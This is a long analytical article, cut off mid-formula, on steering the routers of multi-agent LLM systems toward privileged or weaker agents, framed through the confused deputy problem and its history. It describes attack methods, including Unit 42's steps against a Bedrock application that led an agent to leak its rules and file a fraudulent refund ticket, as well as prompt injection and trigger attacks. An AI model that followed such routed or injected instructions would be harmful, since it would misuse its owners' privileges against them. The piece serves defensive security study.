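# Manipulating task routers to reach higher-privilege agents in multi-agent systems

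## How routers choose agents and where agents get their privileges

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents share work. Each agent is a language model given instructions and tools to carry out tasks. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that an agent runs. The agent's program gives the model the request and any other context, the model's output selects a tool, and the program calls the tool and adds the result to the context. The loop repeats until the model or the program reaches a stopping condition. A tool can be a record lookup, a payment function or another agent.

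The router assigns each task to an agent, called the handling agent. Routers are meant to match tasks to agents' skills, but agents usually also differ in their permissions and in how firmly their makers have restrained them. A person who can influence the router's choice may therefore get the system to do things its owner never intended. Researchers have done this with crafted chat messages, hostile web pages and files, and false descriptions of agents.

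In computer security, a principal is a person, organisation or program that can hold permissions, and a privilege is permission to perform a given operation on a given resource, such as reading a particular order. When agents pass work along a chain, the originating principal is whoever made the request that started it. Safeguards (refusal training, filters, approval steps) limit how an agent uses its privileges.

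A shop might run its support desk on three agents behind one chat window. A general agent answers questions on topics such as opening hours, an orders agent reads orders, and a refunds agent issues refunds up to $500. Customers may read only their own orders, while managers may also issue refunds. The orders agent needs access to every customer's orders because any customer might write in. The refunds agent can issue refunds, although most people using the chat have no right to authorize one.

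### One routing decision

A router receives the user's message, often with the earlier conversation and a short description of each agent. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (Trombino, Pecorella and colleagues, 2025) describes one complete procedure for choosing an agent. The router first checks whether it has recently routed a similar message, and if so, it chooses the same agent. Otherwise, a language model reads the descriptions and gives every agent a confidence score. If the top score passes a threshold, the router sends the message to that agent. If not, the router queries all the agents at once, and each searches its own documents and returns a yes or a no.

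If the threshold is 0.7 and the message about the broken kettle scores 0.3 for the general agent, 0.5 for the orders agent and 0.8 for the refunds agent, the router sends it to the refunds agent. The calculation does not depend on who wrote the message. Agents check permissions when the router queries them, but the router skips that query when it has a confident match.

Agent descriptions can mislead a router even without an attacker. Trombino and colleagues imagine an office with two agents, an office management agent for desks and meeting rooms and a tech support agent for computer problems. An employee reports that their badge doesn't work. Office management handles badges, but neither agent's description mentions them, and "doesn't work" sounds like a technical fault, so the router will probably pick tech support. Someone who wanted to reach tech support could use the same wording on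 purpose.

Some other systems don't choose between agents at all. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a design guide, gives the example of a law firm whose contract software always runs the same four agents in the same order. *Nexus* (2026), a system for connecting agents across clouds and devices, uses written rules. Each rule matches on the tenant (the organisation whose traffic it is), the agent making the call and the operation it requests. The matching rule with the highest priority applies, and if it denies the request, a more permissive rule further down can't allow it. Rewording a request doesn't affect such a rule unless a language model is used to work out which operation the user wants.

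Routers that pick between models to save money often rely on a trained classifier. In the version that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *RerouteGuard*, the classifier estimates from the query $q$ how likely a strong, expensive model is to give a better answer than a weak, cheap one. The router compares that probability with a threshold $\alpha$:

$$R(q)=\begin{cases}\text{strong model} & \text{if } P(\text{strong wins}\mid q)\ge\alpha\\ \text{weak model} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

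The query text is the classifier's only input, and the user writes it.

Some routers can handle a message without calling an agent. *AgentGate* (2026), a router for small devices, has four possible outputs: call one agent, plan work for several, answer directly, or refuse and escalate on grounds such as privacy or authorisation. A router without the last two options has to send every message to at least one agent.

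When the router hands over a task, the next agent may need the full conversation, a summary, or only a new instruction, according to Microsoft's guide. The choice affects what that agent can learn about where its task came from. The full conversation contains the customer's exact words, including any hostile ones. A new instruction, such as "refund order 1182", comes from the router, and the refunds agent's own instructions probably tell it to follow the router's messages. The agent receives the customer's identity only if the designers include it in the handover. *Nexus* can include it in requests between organisations, using an optional short-lived signed statement that authorises only that request and replaces the caller's reusable credential. The receiving router can check the signature, the caller and whether anyone has altered the request in transit.

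### Choosing once and choosing after every result

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, delegates the parts and chooses each next step based on the results, so it routes repeatedly within a single request. Microsoft's *Orchestration Patterns for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a large retailer moved from a one-time router to a similar design. The retailer's chatbot originally detected each customer's intent and sent the query to exactly one agent. Other teams wanted to reuse and combine those agents, so the redesign added a coordinator that decides which agents to call and in what order, then merges their answers. Early tests of the new design showed a notable delay, even in simple cases with two agents.

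Suppose a customer of the shop asks where a parcel is and what happens if it never arrives. A one-time router would send the question to the orders agent and take no further action. An orchestrator would call the orders agent, find in the reply that the carrier had lost the parcel, and might then call the refunds agent. A line in a shipping record would have led to that second call, even though the customer never addressed the refunds agent.

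*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data that agents produce from the metadata that coordinates them (status reports, error messages and progress updates). An orchestrator chooses its next step largely from the metadata. More elaborate orchestrators also keep a task ledger, a plan that they revise as reports come in. In an example from Microsoft's guide, an orchestrator handling a service outage drops its plan to undo a software release once a diagnostics agent reports a database problem. Operators want orchestrators to respond to reports in this way, but Triedman and colleagues argue that hostile content exploits the same responsiveness.

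In a handoff design, the agent working on a task decides whether to pass it on and to which agent, without a central orchestrator. Microsoft's Agent Framework has developers declare in advance which agents can hand tasks to which others. If the shop's developer doesn't allow handoffs from the general agent to the refunds agent, no prompt can make the general agent transfer a task directly to the refunds agent, but the task may still reach it through the orders agent.

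### Where an agent's authority comes from

How much harm a bad routing choice can do depends on whose permissions apply once the handling agent starts work.

An agent's privileges are often its own. Microsoft's identity platform offers agents an autonomous mode built on a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. (In a variant, the agent gets its own user account, which can include a mailbox.) In the autonomous mode, the agent's token, the digital pass it shows other services, carries permissions that an administrator assigned directly. According to Microsoft's documentation, this mode doesn't use permissions delegated by a user. The shop's refunds agent would then hold a standing permission to refund up to $500, and the payment system would receive the same valid request whether a manager or a customer had started the conversation.

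An agent can also work with the authority of the user who invoked it. A crude way to arrange this is to give the agent the user's password or run it under the user's login on their own computer. NIST, the US standards institute, warns in *Back to the Future* that an agent on a local login can impersonate the user with broad access, and that sharing credentials leaves gaps in accountability. Delegation through OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, is more orderly. The user logs in at a separate authorisation server and approves limited access. In the scheme of Kasselman and colleagues, the token names both the agent and the user, and the service that holds the data must take the user's identity into account before granting access. An orders agent with a customer's token can then open only that customer's orders.

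The narrowest source of privileges is a token for one task. Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for passing authority along a chain of internal services. A service exchanges the broad token it received for a short-lived one that carries details such as the amount and a unique identifier, and is valid only for that transaction and amount. A token for a $40 refund on order 1182 can't be used for a $480 refund on a different order. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version, so the details may still change.

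Agents with broad standing permissions persist even though narrow tokens exist, partly because of haste. NIST observes that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype running, and such a key gives whoever presents it access to everything behind an interface. The other reason is a design problem. Microsoft's guide says that agents need broad access to knowledge stores to serve all users, yet must not return data that the particular user could not open. The guide's solution is to filter by user inside every agent, so an agent that lacks the filter exposes whatever its account can read to anyone whose request the router sends to it.

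Hiding an agent's credentials from the language model does not help much against router manipulation, because an attacker who can get the refunds agent to issue a refund does not need the agent's credentials. Kasselman and colleagues forbid the model any access to them so that hostile text cannot make the model reveal them.

### Weaker safeguards

Two agents with identical permissions may still refuse different requests, for example because one runs on a cheaper model or lacks the other's approval step.

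Zhang and colleagues measured how large such a difference can be. They tested 50 harmful questions, each asked plainly and through each of four known methods for getting around a model's refusals, for a total of 250 prompts. The prompts succeeded 10.4% of the time against GPT-4o, their strong model, and 76% of the time against Mixtral-8x7B, their weak one. Both models are now old and four fifths of the prompts were purpose-built attacks, so neither figure is a guide to how current products would respond to an ordinary harmful question. But the gap shows that an attacker who can steer prompts from the strong model to the weak one can make many otherwise unsuccessful prompts work. Permission tables don't record this difference, so an audit of who may do what would miss it.

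### The attack

Write $P(x)$ for the operations that $x$ has permission to perform, and $R(m)$ for the agent that the router picks when it receives input $m$. The attacker $u$ wants an operation $o$, some agent $a$ has permission for it, and the attacker finds an input such that

$$o\notin P(u),\qquad o\in P(a),\qquad R(m)=a,$$

and agent $a$, in carrying out the task that results, performs $o$. With an orchestrator, $a$ may come in several steps after the input arrives. Where weaker safeguards are the prize, the second condition becomes that $a$ will do what the other agents refuse.

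On the support desk, a customer describes a faulty product in words that match the refunds agent's description. The router sends the message to that agent, which pays out $480 under its own service account. The agent would have refused if it had checked whether the request originated with a manager, so reaching it was not harmful in itself. In computer security, a program that uses its own authority for a requester who lacks it is called a confused deputy. Manipulating the router gives the requester access to such a program.

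The attacker may be a user of the system or an outsider. In Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, a study from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, the attacker is a legitimate user of a chatbot. Triedman and colleagues assume an outsider who cannot send messages to the system but controls a web page or file that it will read. Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Firewall*, let the attacker change the request or supply an agent's description. They treat the router itself as a privileged component because its decisions determine which tools and actions are used.

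*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation differently, as any action by an agent outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. This definition works for the manager whose agent reads a hostile email, because paying the email's author was never part of the manager's request. It fits the dishonest customer's case poorly, because the customer's request does require a refund. Comparing the operation with the attacker's permissions covers both cases, since neither the customer nor the email's author may order a refund.

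Two better-known attacks look similar. In jailbreaking, a user words a request so that a model produces something it was trained to refuse. In prompt injection, a model treats text as instructions even though the text's author has no right to instruct it. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. The instruction can work because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything in its input.

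An attacker can manipulate a router with either a jailbreak or a prompt injection. A jailbreak changes what one model will produce without changing anyone's permissions. An ordinary injection misuses the tools of the agent that reads it, and David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If that agent's output can influence a router, the worst case also includes what the attacker could do with the tools of every agent the router might call next. Some routing attacks need neither technique. The customer's message about a faulty product contains no forbidden request or hidden command, so a filter that looks for those won't catch it.

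## The confused deputy in operating systems and phones

The confused deputy problem and most of its proposed fixes predate language models by decades. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed inessential details.

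### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Tymshare's customers could run a Fortran compiler stored in a system directory called SYSX, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a permission called the "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

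Tymshare kept its billing records in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy describes problems with three obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the output code predated that directory name, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

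The compiler's output code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became dangerous when the staff gave the compiler the license for an unrelated purpose. The staff could have noticed the danger only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Changing the operating system's rules was no easier. Each clause that let programs open more files made some previously safe program unsafe, and each restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

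Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. It was supposed to use the company's authority for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority to use for each file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. The fix did not generalise, because some applications soon needed more than two hats and programs needed permission for things besides files.

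### Ambient authority and a formal definition

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program presents no credentials when it asks to open a file, and the operating system allows or refuses the request.

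Web browsers have the same weakness. A browser attaches the user's login cookies to every request it sends to a site, even when a hostile page triggered the request. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* traces two attacks to this. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page sends a request to a site such as the user's webmail under the user's login. In clickjacking, it lays an invisible privileged button over a game, so the user presses it while trying to play. Many sites prevent the forgery by putting an unguessable secret in each legitimate form. The hostile page can't supply the secret, so the site rejects its request even though the cookies are valid.

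Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives the confused deputy a formal definition. With $P(x)$ again standing for what $x$ may do, and each privilege written as a pair $(o,r)$ of operation and resource, a user $U$ and a deputy $D$ produce a confused deputy when

$$(o,r)\notin P(U),\qquad (o,r)\in P(D),$$

$U$ sends a request to $D$, which causes $D$ to perform $o$ on $r$. At Tymshare, $U$ was the customer, $D$ was the compiler, and $(o,r)$ was the privilege of writing to BILL. In an attack on a router, the attacker must also get the request to $D$.

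Read literally, the definition also covers the compiler's ordinary work. Customers had no permission to write to STAT, but the compiler did, and it wrote there whenever a customer ran it. Gallo avoids this problem by letting $P(U)$ include operations that $U$ is entitled to cause, as well as those $U$ can perform directly. A customer was entitled to cause an entry in STAT by running the compiler, but not to cause any change to BILL. How well the definition works therefore depends on how accurately someone has listed what each user is entitled to cause.

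Alan Karp proposes a simpler test in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread that Miller started. Under this test, a deputy is confused when it uses its own permissions on a resource that someone else designated. The Tymshare customer designated BILL and never mentioned STAT. The test works well for files but less well for a support desk, where a customer may only describe a broken kettle and leave the agent to work out that a payment should follow.

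### Capabilities

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants specified access to it. Tymshare would have installed the compiler with a capability to STAT and no license for the rest of SYSX. A customer who wanted debugging output would have passed the compiler a capability to the receiving file instead of the file's name. The compiler would then have used its own capability to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output.

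A customer could not have used the compiler to destroy BILL or STAT, because the compiler would have accepted capabilities instead of file names, and the customer held no capability to either file. Someone with legitimate access to another file in SYSX could still have sent output there, which the crude repairs would have prevented. The compiler would not have needed to check file names.

According to Miller and colleagues, requiring programs to select their authority is necessary but not sufficient. A deputy that tries every key on its ring can still open a door for the wrong person. It has to remember what each key is for, which it can do only if it knows the context in which the key arrived. Capabilities help because a request to use a resource must arrive with the authority to use it.

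Miller and colleagues answer the objections that nobody can take a capability back and that holders can pass copies to anyone. If Alice wants to give Bob access to a file for a week, she can give him a capability to a small forwarding program that passes his requests on to the file. At the end of the week she tells the forwarder to stop. Bob still holds his capability, but neither it nor any copies he made give access to the file. Holders can pass capabilities only to those they already have a capability to contact, so a designer can isolate a program by never connecting it to the others.

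A system can control how capabilities spread only if it keeps them separate from ordinary data. If a capability is just a string of characters, anyone who has it and can send text can pass it on. Unguessable web addresses and most of the tokens that AI agents use work this way.

Gallo argues that passing a capability with a request rules out the classic confused deputy for that request, but that a program that keeps the capability and applies it to a later, unrelated request can become confused again. Several token schemes for AI agents try to extend the protection along a whole chain of requests.

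Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of a system's storage, but he reports that capability-based systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent ones because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He was senior architect at Key Logic, which built the capability-based system KeyKOS, so he was not a neutral source. He also warns that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. Most agent platforms today would be adding capabilities to existing mechanisms in the same way.

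### Can access control lists do the same job?

Most operating systems keep an access control list with each resource of who may use it. Lists and capabilities appear to hold the same information. In a table with a row for each program or user and a column for each resource, an access control list is one column and a program's set of capabilities is one row. Miller and colleagues argue that the table is misleading because it leaves out how programs refer to resources. With lists, a program refers to a resource by a name that carries no permission, so one party can supply the name while another supplies the permission, as when the Tymshare customer supplied "BILL" and the compiler supplied the license.

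Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009) argues more broadly that access control lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two principals interact, because the messages between them do not preserve the information the decision requires. Close (2009) gave a worked example on a web standards mailing list that June. A photo manager and a printing service keep their files with the same storage company. To print a photo, the photo manager asks the printing service for a new print job. The printing service creates an empty file at the storage company, gives the photo manager permission to write to it, and replies with its address. The photo manager then asks the storage company to copy the photo to that address.

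A hostile printer could reply with the address of one of the user's other photos. The photo manager would send the same kind of copy request as before. The storage company would see that the request came from the photo manager, which is allowed to write to both files, and would overwrite the second photo. Every identity check would have identified the requester correctly.

Ian Hickson replied in the same discussion that the photo manager's mistake was to trust potentially hostile input. Close asked what check it should have made. It could perhaps have compared the address with a list of its own photos, but Hardy rejected this repair for BILL, and it fails if the photo manager can write to a file that isn't on the list. If addresses were unguessable and themselves granted access, the printer could not have named a photo it had no access to, and the photo manager would not have needed a check.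 Karp adds that a deputy cannot always look up what its requester may do, because knowing this can itself break the rules in some settings, such as those under the US health privacy law HIPAA.

The best defence of access control lists is that they can recognise more than the immediate requester. In Abadi, Birrell and Wobber's *Access Control in a World of Software Diversity* (2005), a principal's name records the program that logged the user in, the user, and each program started since. If Ted logs in and runs a compiler, its requests come from "the login program, acting as Ted, then the compiler". An access control list is then a pattern that these names must match. One pattern might admit Ted only when he is using Microsoft Word, while another might admit a particular program no matter who is running it.

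With this design, Tymshare could have let the compiler write to STAT for any customer and let only an accounting program write to BILL. This would have stopped the attack on the billing records, but a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file, because the debugging output and the statistics come from the same chain of programs. Hardy reminds anyone attempting a solution without capabilities that STAT needs protection too. The design allows the compiler to take on a separate named role when it writes statistics, which would have protected STAT, but the compiler's programmers would have had to think of doing this, just as they would have had to think of switching hats.

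Close's example is harder for the design to handle. The printer only answered a question and never started the photo manager, so it would not appear in the chain behind the copy request, and no pattern could exclude it. Abadi and colleagues considered only a single computer and left distributed systems to future work.

The two sides never agreed. Miller (2009) wrote that December that he knew of no paper that had answered the capability side's analysis of the confused deputy. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple doubted that the literature Miller cited settled how to design secure systems. He was also not sure what to conclude from the comments Miller had linked to, by the referees who rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*. The capability side still seems right on the narrower point that an access control list that checks only the immediate requester cannot distinguish requests a deputy makes for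 itself from those it makes for others. Lists that match whole chains of requesters do better, provided the chain includes everyone who influenced the deputy. Karp reported in 2026 that many of the people he works with on AI agent safety still attribute the problem to missing input checks or excessive permissions.

### Android apps that lent out their permissions

On traditional computers, a program usually runs with all the permissions of the user who started it. Android gave each app its own permissions, which in 2011 the user approved at installation. Apps can also send each other messages, so an app without permission to do something can ask an app that has it. Felt, Wang and colleagues, in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), studied what happens when the app with permission agrees without involving the user. They call this permission re-delegation and treat it as a special case of the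 confused deputy.

Felt and colleagues examined 872 apps: the 16 core apps in Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it had consequential permissions and exposed an unprotected component that other apps could contact in the background. They found 320 apps (37%) at risk, including 11 of the 16 core apps. Some of these could still have been safe if their code checked which app was calling, but in a random sample of 50 apps with public components, only one used such a check to protect a component of this kind.

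To find actual vulnerabilities, they built a tool that disassembled the core apps' code and searched it for paths from a public entry point to a protected system function. They then wrote test attacks for those paths. Fifteen attacks across five core apps worked, and none was visible to the user. The tool could not follow some kinds of program structure, so there were probably more vulnerabilities. The study did not test the popular third-party apps this way, so the 37% measures exposure, not confirmed flaws.

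One of the five apps was Settings, the phone's control panel. When the user pressed a button to turn on Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS, the visible part of Settings sent a message to a background part, which made the change. The background part accepted the same message from any app, so an app with no permissions could switch all three on or off. Any app could also make a service in Desk Clock play an alarm with no end time, which rang and vibrated until the user killed the process. Google's Android team confirmed and fixed several of the flaws.

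Felt and colleagues rejected capabilities as a defence because a carelessly written deputy could use its own capabilities where it should have used the requester's. They did not expect developers to take more care, since re-delegating a permission does not harm the deputy. They also rejected taint tracking, which marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through a program. Tracking both the data and its influence on the program's decisions would have slowed programs more than tenfold, and the marks would probably have spread until the system blocked legitimate work.

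### Lowering permissions and carrying the call chain

Their own defence, IPC Inspection, works in the operating system and needs no cooperation from the deputy. (IPC stands for inter-process communication, the passing of messages between programs.) When app $A$ sends a message to app $B$, the operating system reduces $B$ to the permissions that both apps hold:

$$P_{\text{after}}(B)=P_{\text{before}}(B)\cap P_{\text{before}}(A)$$

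$A$ keeps its original permissions. If $B$ then contacts a third app, that app drops to the permissions common to all three, so an app with few permissions gains nothing by going through intermediaries. If an app with no permissions messages Settings, it reaches a copy of Settings that cannot change the Wi-Fi settings. The operating system starts this copy separately because the user might be working in Settings, and it leaves the user's copy alone. In tests on a modified version of Android 2.2, IPC Inspection stopped all the attacks.

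IPC Inspection also burdens honest apps. Beer Cloud, which found nearby bars serving a given beer, identified bottles by calling a barcode scanner app. Under IPC Inspection, it would have needed camera permission itself, although it never used the camera directly. An app that reported recently played songs would have needed four extra permissions to talk to the phone's music player, even though the player did not use all four for that purpose. The music player also had to stay running as a single instance, so each message from an app with fewer permissions could have reduced the player's own permissions until it closed, unless its developer restricted which apps could contact it. In a random sample of 20 apps, 11 either offered services to other apps or used other apps' services, and might have needed changes. Felt and colleagues suggest asking the user to approve a blocked action when an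 app attempts it, which would reduce the need for extra permissions but add more prompts.

IPC Inspection also leaves some attacks possible. A deputy can store a request and carry it out after its full permissions return. It can also hand over sensitive data that it obtained earlier for its own purposes. Replies do not lower permissions, so an app with few permissions can send a malicious answer to a more privileged app that consults it. Felt and colleagues exempted replies deliberately. If replies lowered permissions, Beer Cloud would lose its location permission when it received the barcode scanner's result, and could no longer look for a bar. They judged attacks through replies to be uncommon.

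*QUIRE* (Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, 2011) leaves apps' permissions unchanged and sends each request with a list of the apps it came through. If a game asks a mapping app for the phone's location, and the mapping app asks the location service, the service receives the request with the chain "game, then mapping app". It grants access only if every app in the chain has permission. An app can lie about who called it, but it gains nothing, because adding names to the chain never adds permissions. An app cannot leave itself out, because the receiving side adds the caller's name using information from the operating system.

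Sometimes a deputy has a good reason to act for an app with fewer permissions. Quire lets the deputy drop its caller from the chain and make the request in its own name, so a mapping app could choose to show a map to a game that isn't allowed to read the location itself. IPC Inspection leaves this option out because its designers expected developers to restore their permissions every time something failed. Quire is more flexible, but a developer who drops callers carelessly reintroduces the confused deputy problem.

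Carrying the extra information added little overhead. In the worst case, a call that did no other work, Quire added about 70 microseconds (a 21% slowdown) for one step between apps and about 145 microseconds (20%) for two. The prototype tracked callers only for functions that a developer had marked, although Dietz and colleagues say a finished version would cover every call. Quire handles delayed work better than IPC Inspection, because a deputy that queues a request can save the chain of callers and present it later. Like IPC Inspection, it doesn't stop an app from sharing cached data. For example, a mapping app that already has the location can pass it on without making a protected call.

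### When the deputy is a language model

The Tymshare compiler was at least predictable. The same command would overwrite the same file every time, and a programmer could find the places where the code wrote output and attach the right authority to each. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe an agent's next action $a_t$ as a random draw:

$$a_t\sim f(\,\cdot\mid p,\ \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1},\ M_t)$$

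Here $f$ is the language model, $p$ is the user's prompt, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier actions and their results, and $M_t$ is the agent's stored memory. The same inputs can lead to a refund on one run and a refusal on the next. An agent that refuses an attack once may therefore comply when the attacker tries again, and a developer cannot rule this out by reading the code.

Chance also makes the formal definition harder to apply, because the definition requires the deputy to act as a consequence of the user's request. Anyone could trace the loss of the billing records to the file name that the customer typed, but an agent's action depends on the model's whole input. Siu and colleagues point out that nothing explicitly records which part of the input led to the action, so investigators have to infer it from the workings of a neural network. They define an ideal function that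 would identify the responsible input, but they present it as something defences must approximate and do not claim that anyone can build it perfectly.

Requests can also arrive inside data. The compiler only compiled a customer's program, so a comment in it asking for the billing file would have had no effect. A language model may obey such a comment, which is indirect prompt injection, and whoever wrote the text then takes the role of $U$. The wording alone does not show whether a request is legitimate. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a certain file, which is legitimate when an authorised user gives it and an attack when an outsider plants it.

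Replies therefore matter much more for agents than they did for phones. Much of the outside text an agent reads arrives in the results of tool calls, and an orchestrator uses those results to choose the next agent. Control-flow hijacking works by this route. A version of IPC Inspection that also applied to replies would block it, but an orchestrator would then lose permissions after reading almost any web page, much as Beer Cloud would have after scanning a bottle. Quire's chain, by contrast, would show who asked the orchestrator to start work but not who wrote the page that redirected it.

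Capabilities still provide some protection. A capability for a single refund would limit the shop's refunds agent to that refund whatever the model outputs, as a transaction token would. But an agent that serves many people may hold many capabilities, and if the model chooses among them, hostile text can influence the choice. Code outside the model then has to track which capability belongs to which request.

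## Requests written to reach a particular agent

An ordinary user with only chat access to a multi-agent system can word a request so that the router sends it to a chosen agent. The user doesn't need to see the system's code or settings, or plant text in the files it reads. In April 2026, Unit 42 published tests of what such a user could do to an application built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI software from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS.

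### Bedrock's two routing modes

In Bedrock's multi-agent feature, a supervisor agent manages several others, which AWS calls collaborators. The developer describes each collaborator's job in ordinary language, and the supervisor uses these descriptions to route requests. AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of a mortgage assistant with one collaborator for existing mortgages, one for new applications and one for general questions. AWS advises developers to define each role clearly and minimise overlap. This makes routing more accurate, but it probably also helps an attacker, because a message on a single topic then has only one likely destination.

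Developers using multi-agent collaboration in Amazon Bedrock choose between two modes. In Supervisor mode, the supervisor breaks down or paraphrases every request and calls collaborators one after another or in parallel. Supervisor with Routing mode adds a lightweight router that sends simple requests directly to one collaborator, whose answer goes back to the user without involving the supervisor. If a request is complex or its intention is unclear, the supervisor handles it. AWS's *Introducing multi-agent collaboration capability for Amazon Bedrock (preview)* presents the second mode as a way to handle easy and hard questions efficiently within one system.

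An attacker has to write differently for each mode. In Supervisor mode, the supervisor's paraphrase may remove the wording the attack depends on. In the routing mode, a message skips the supervisor only if it looks simple.

AWS has since renamed the service Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic, which closed to new customers on July 30, 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* gives no end date. AWS recommends AgentCore as the replacement. AgentCore can imitate a supervisor by letting agents use one another as tools, but it has no straightforward equivalent of the routing mode.

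### From the chat window to the ticket tool

Unit 42 ran a sample application that AWS publishes for teaching in its own AWS accounts and attacked it. The application has a supervisor agent and three collaborators, which forecast energy consumption, advise on solar panels and manage peak loads. All four agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with Bedrock's default prompt templates. The researchers left off Bedrock's guardrails, which filter inputs and outputs, and its pre-processing step, which classifies requests before any agent works on them.

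The researchers first had to find out which mode the application was using. The default templates give the router and the supervisor different material, so the researchers wrote a test message that would produce a different answer depending on whether the router or the supervisor read it. This step would have been harder if the developer had rewritten the templates.

Next, the researchers needed to know which agents existed. They sent a request too broad for any single collaborator, so that it would reach the supervisor in either mode. The supervisor's template prohibited it from disclosing its tools or the names of its agents, so the researchers asked for a general account of what each collaborator could do. The supervisor's reply left out the names but described the agents well enough to identify each one's purpose.

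Other systems also reveal their structure. In *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked 810 synthetic applications using only queries and final answers. They recovered agents' prompts and task instructions with an average success rate of 87%, and the system's architecture with a rate of 92% in most cases. Keeping the list of agents secret would also be a weak defence for a support desk, because it has to tell customers that it handles refunds.

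The third step was to get a message to the chosen agent. In routing mode, the researchers only had to refer clearly to the agent's subject. In Supervisor mode, they identified the agent by its function and told the supervisor to pass the message on unchanged.

Once their messages reached the intended agents, the researchers demonstrated three kinds of misuse. The solar panel agent paraphrased its instructions, including its operating rules. The peak load agent described its tools in detail, including the inputs each one required. In the most serious case, the researchers got the solar panel agent to create a fraudulent support ticket that granted the attacker a refund and free credits. The agent should have used the ticket tool only for solar panel problems that it couldn't resolve automatically. According to the tool's log, the agent called it with exactly the content the attacker supplied.

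A ticket is only a record, so a real company's loss would depend on whether the staff or software handling tickets checked the claim before paying. Any user of the sample application could also reach the solar panel agent by asking an honest question about solar panels, so the manipulation gave the attacker control over what that agent received more than it gave access to a restricted agent. Unit 42 demonstrates the attacks but doesn't report success rates, so developers can't learn from the study how often such messages would work.

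### The filter that stopped these attacks

Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. AWS suggested turning on the guardrail for prompt attacks, and the researchers confirmed that this stopped every attack they had demonstrated. Amazon's security team and the researchers also confirmed that the pre-processing step blocks these attacks when properly configured. The sample application was exposed because its protections were off, and a developer could have turned them on without redesigning the application.

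This is good evidence that the filter recognises these particular messages, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who adapts. The researchers demonstrated their attacks with the filter off, and the study reports no attempt to rewrite the messages to get past it. A real user whose message is blocked can reword it and try again, with little risk if nobody is watching for repeated failures.

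Some of the messages were also fairly easy to recognise, because few customers ask about an assistant's internal rules or tell it to forward text word for word. A false report of a broken solar panel, like the shop customer's complaint about a faulty product, would contain nothing so unusual.

According to AWS, existing guardrails still apply when customers move to AgentCore, but the new platform does not directly reproduce the separate pre-processing prompt.

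### Attacks split between a request and an agent

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attacker who writes the user's request and has also tampered with the hidden prompt template of one agent, perhaps one that an outside company supplies. The request contains a trigger, a piece of text that looks harmless, and the template is also meant to look harmless. The attack works only if the router sends the trigger to the agent with the altered template.

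In one example, a traveller asks for flights, a rewards balance and nearby hotels. The system splits the request into three parts and sends each to a different agent. The trigger is in the rewards part, and the compromised agent is the one that handles accounts. The attack has no effect if the rewards part goes to any other agent.

The experiments used a simulated router. For a part $s$ of the request, the probability that it reaches the compromised agent $a^*$ is

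$$\Pr[a=a^*\mid s]=\min\bigl(1,\ \alpha I_{\text{acc}}(s)+\rho I_{\text{acc}}(s)I_k(s)\bigr)$$

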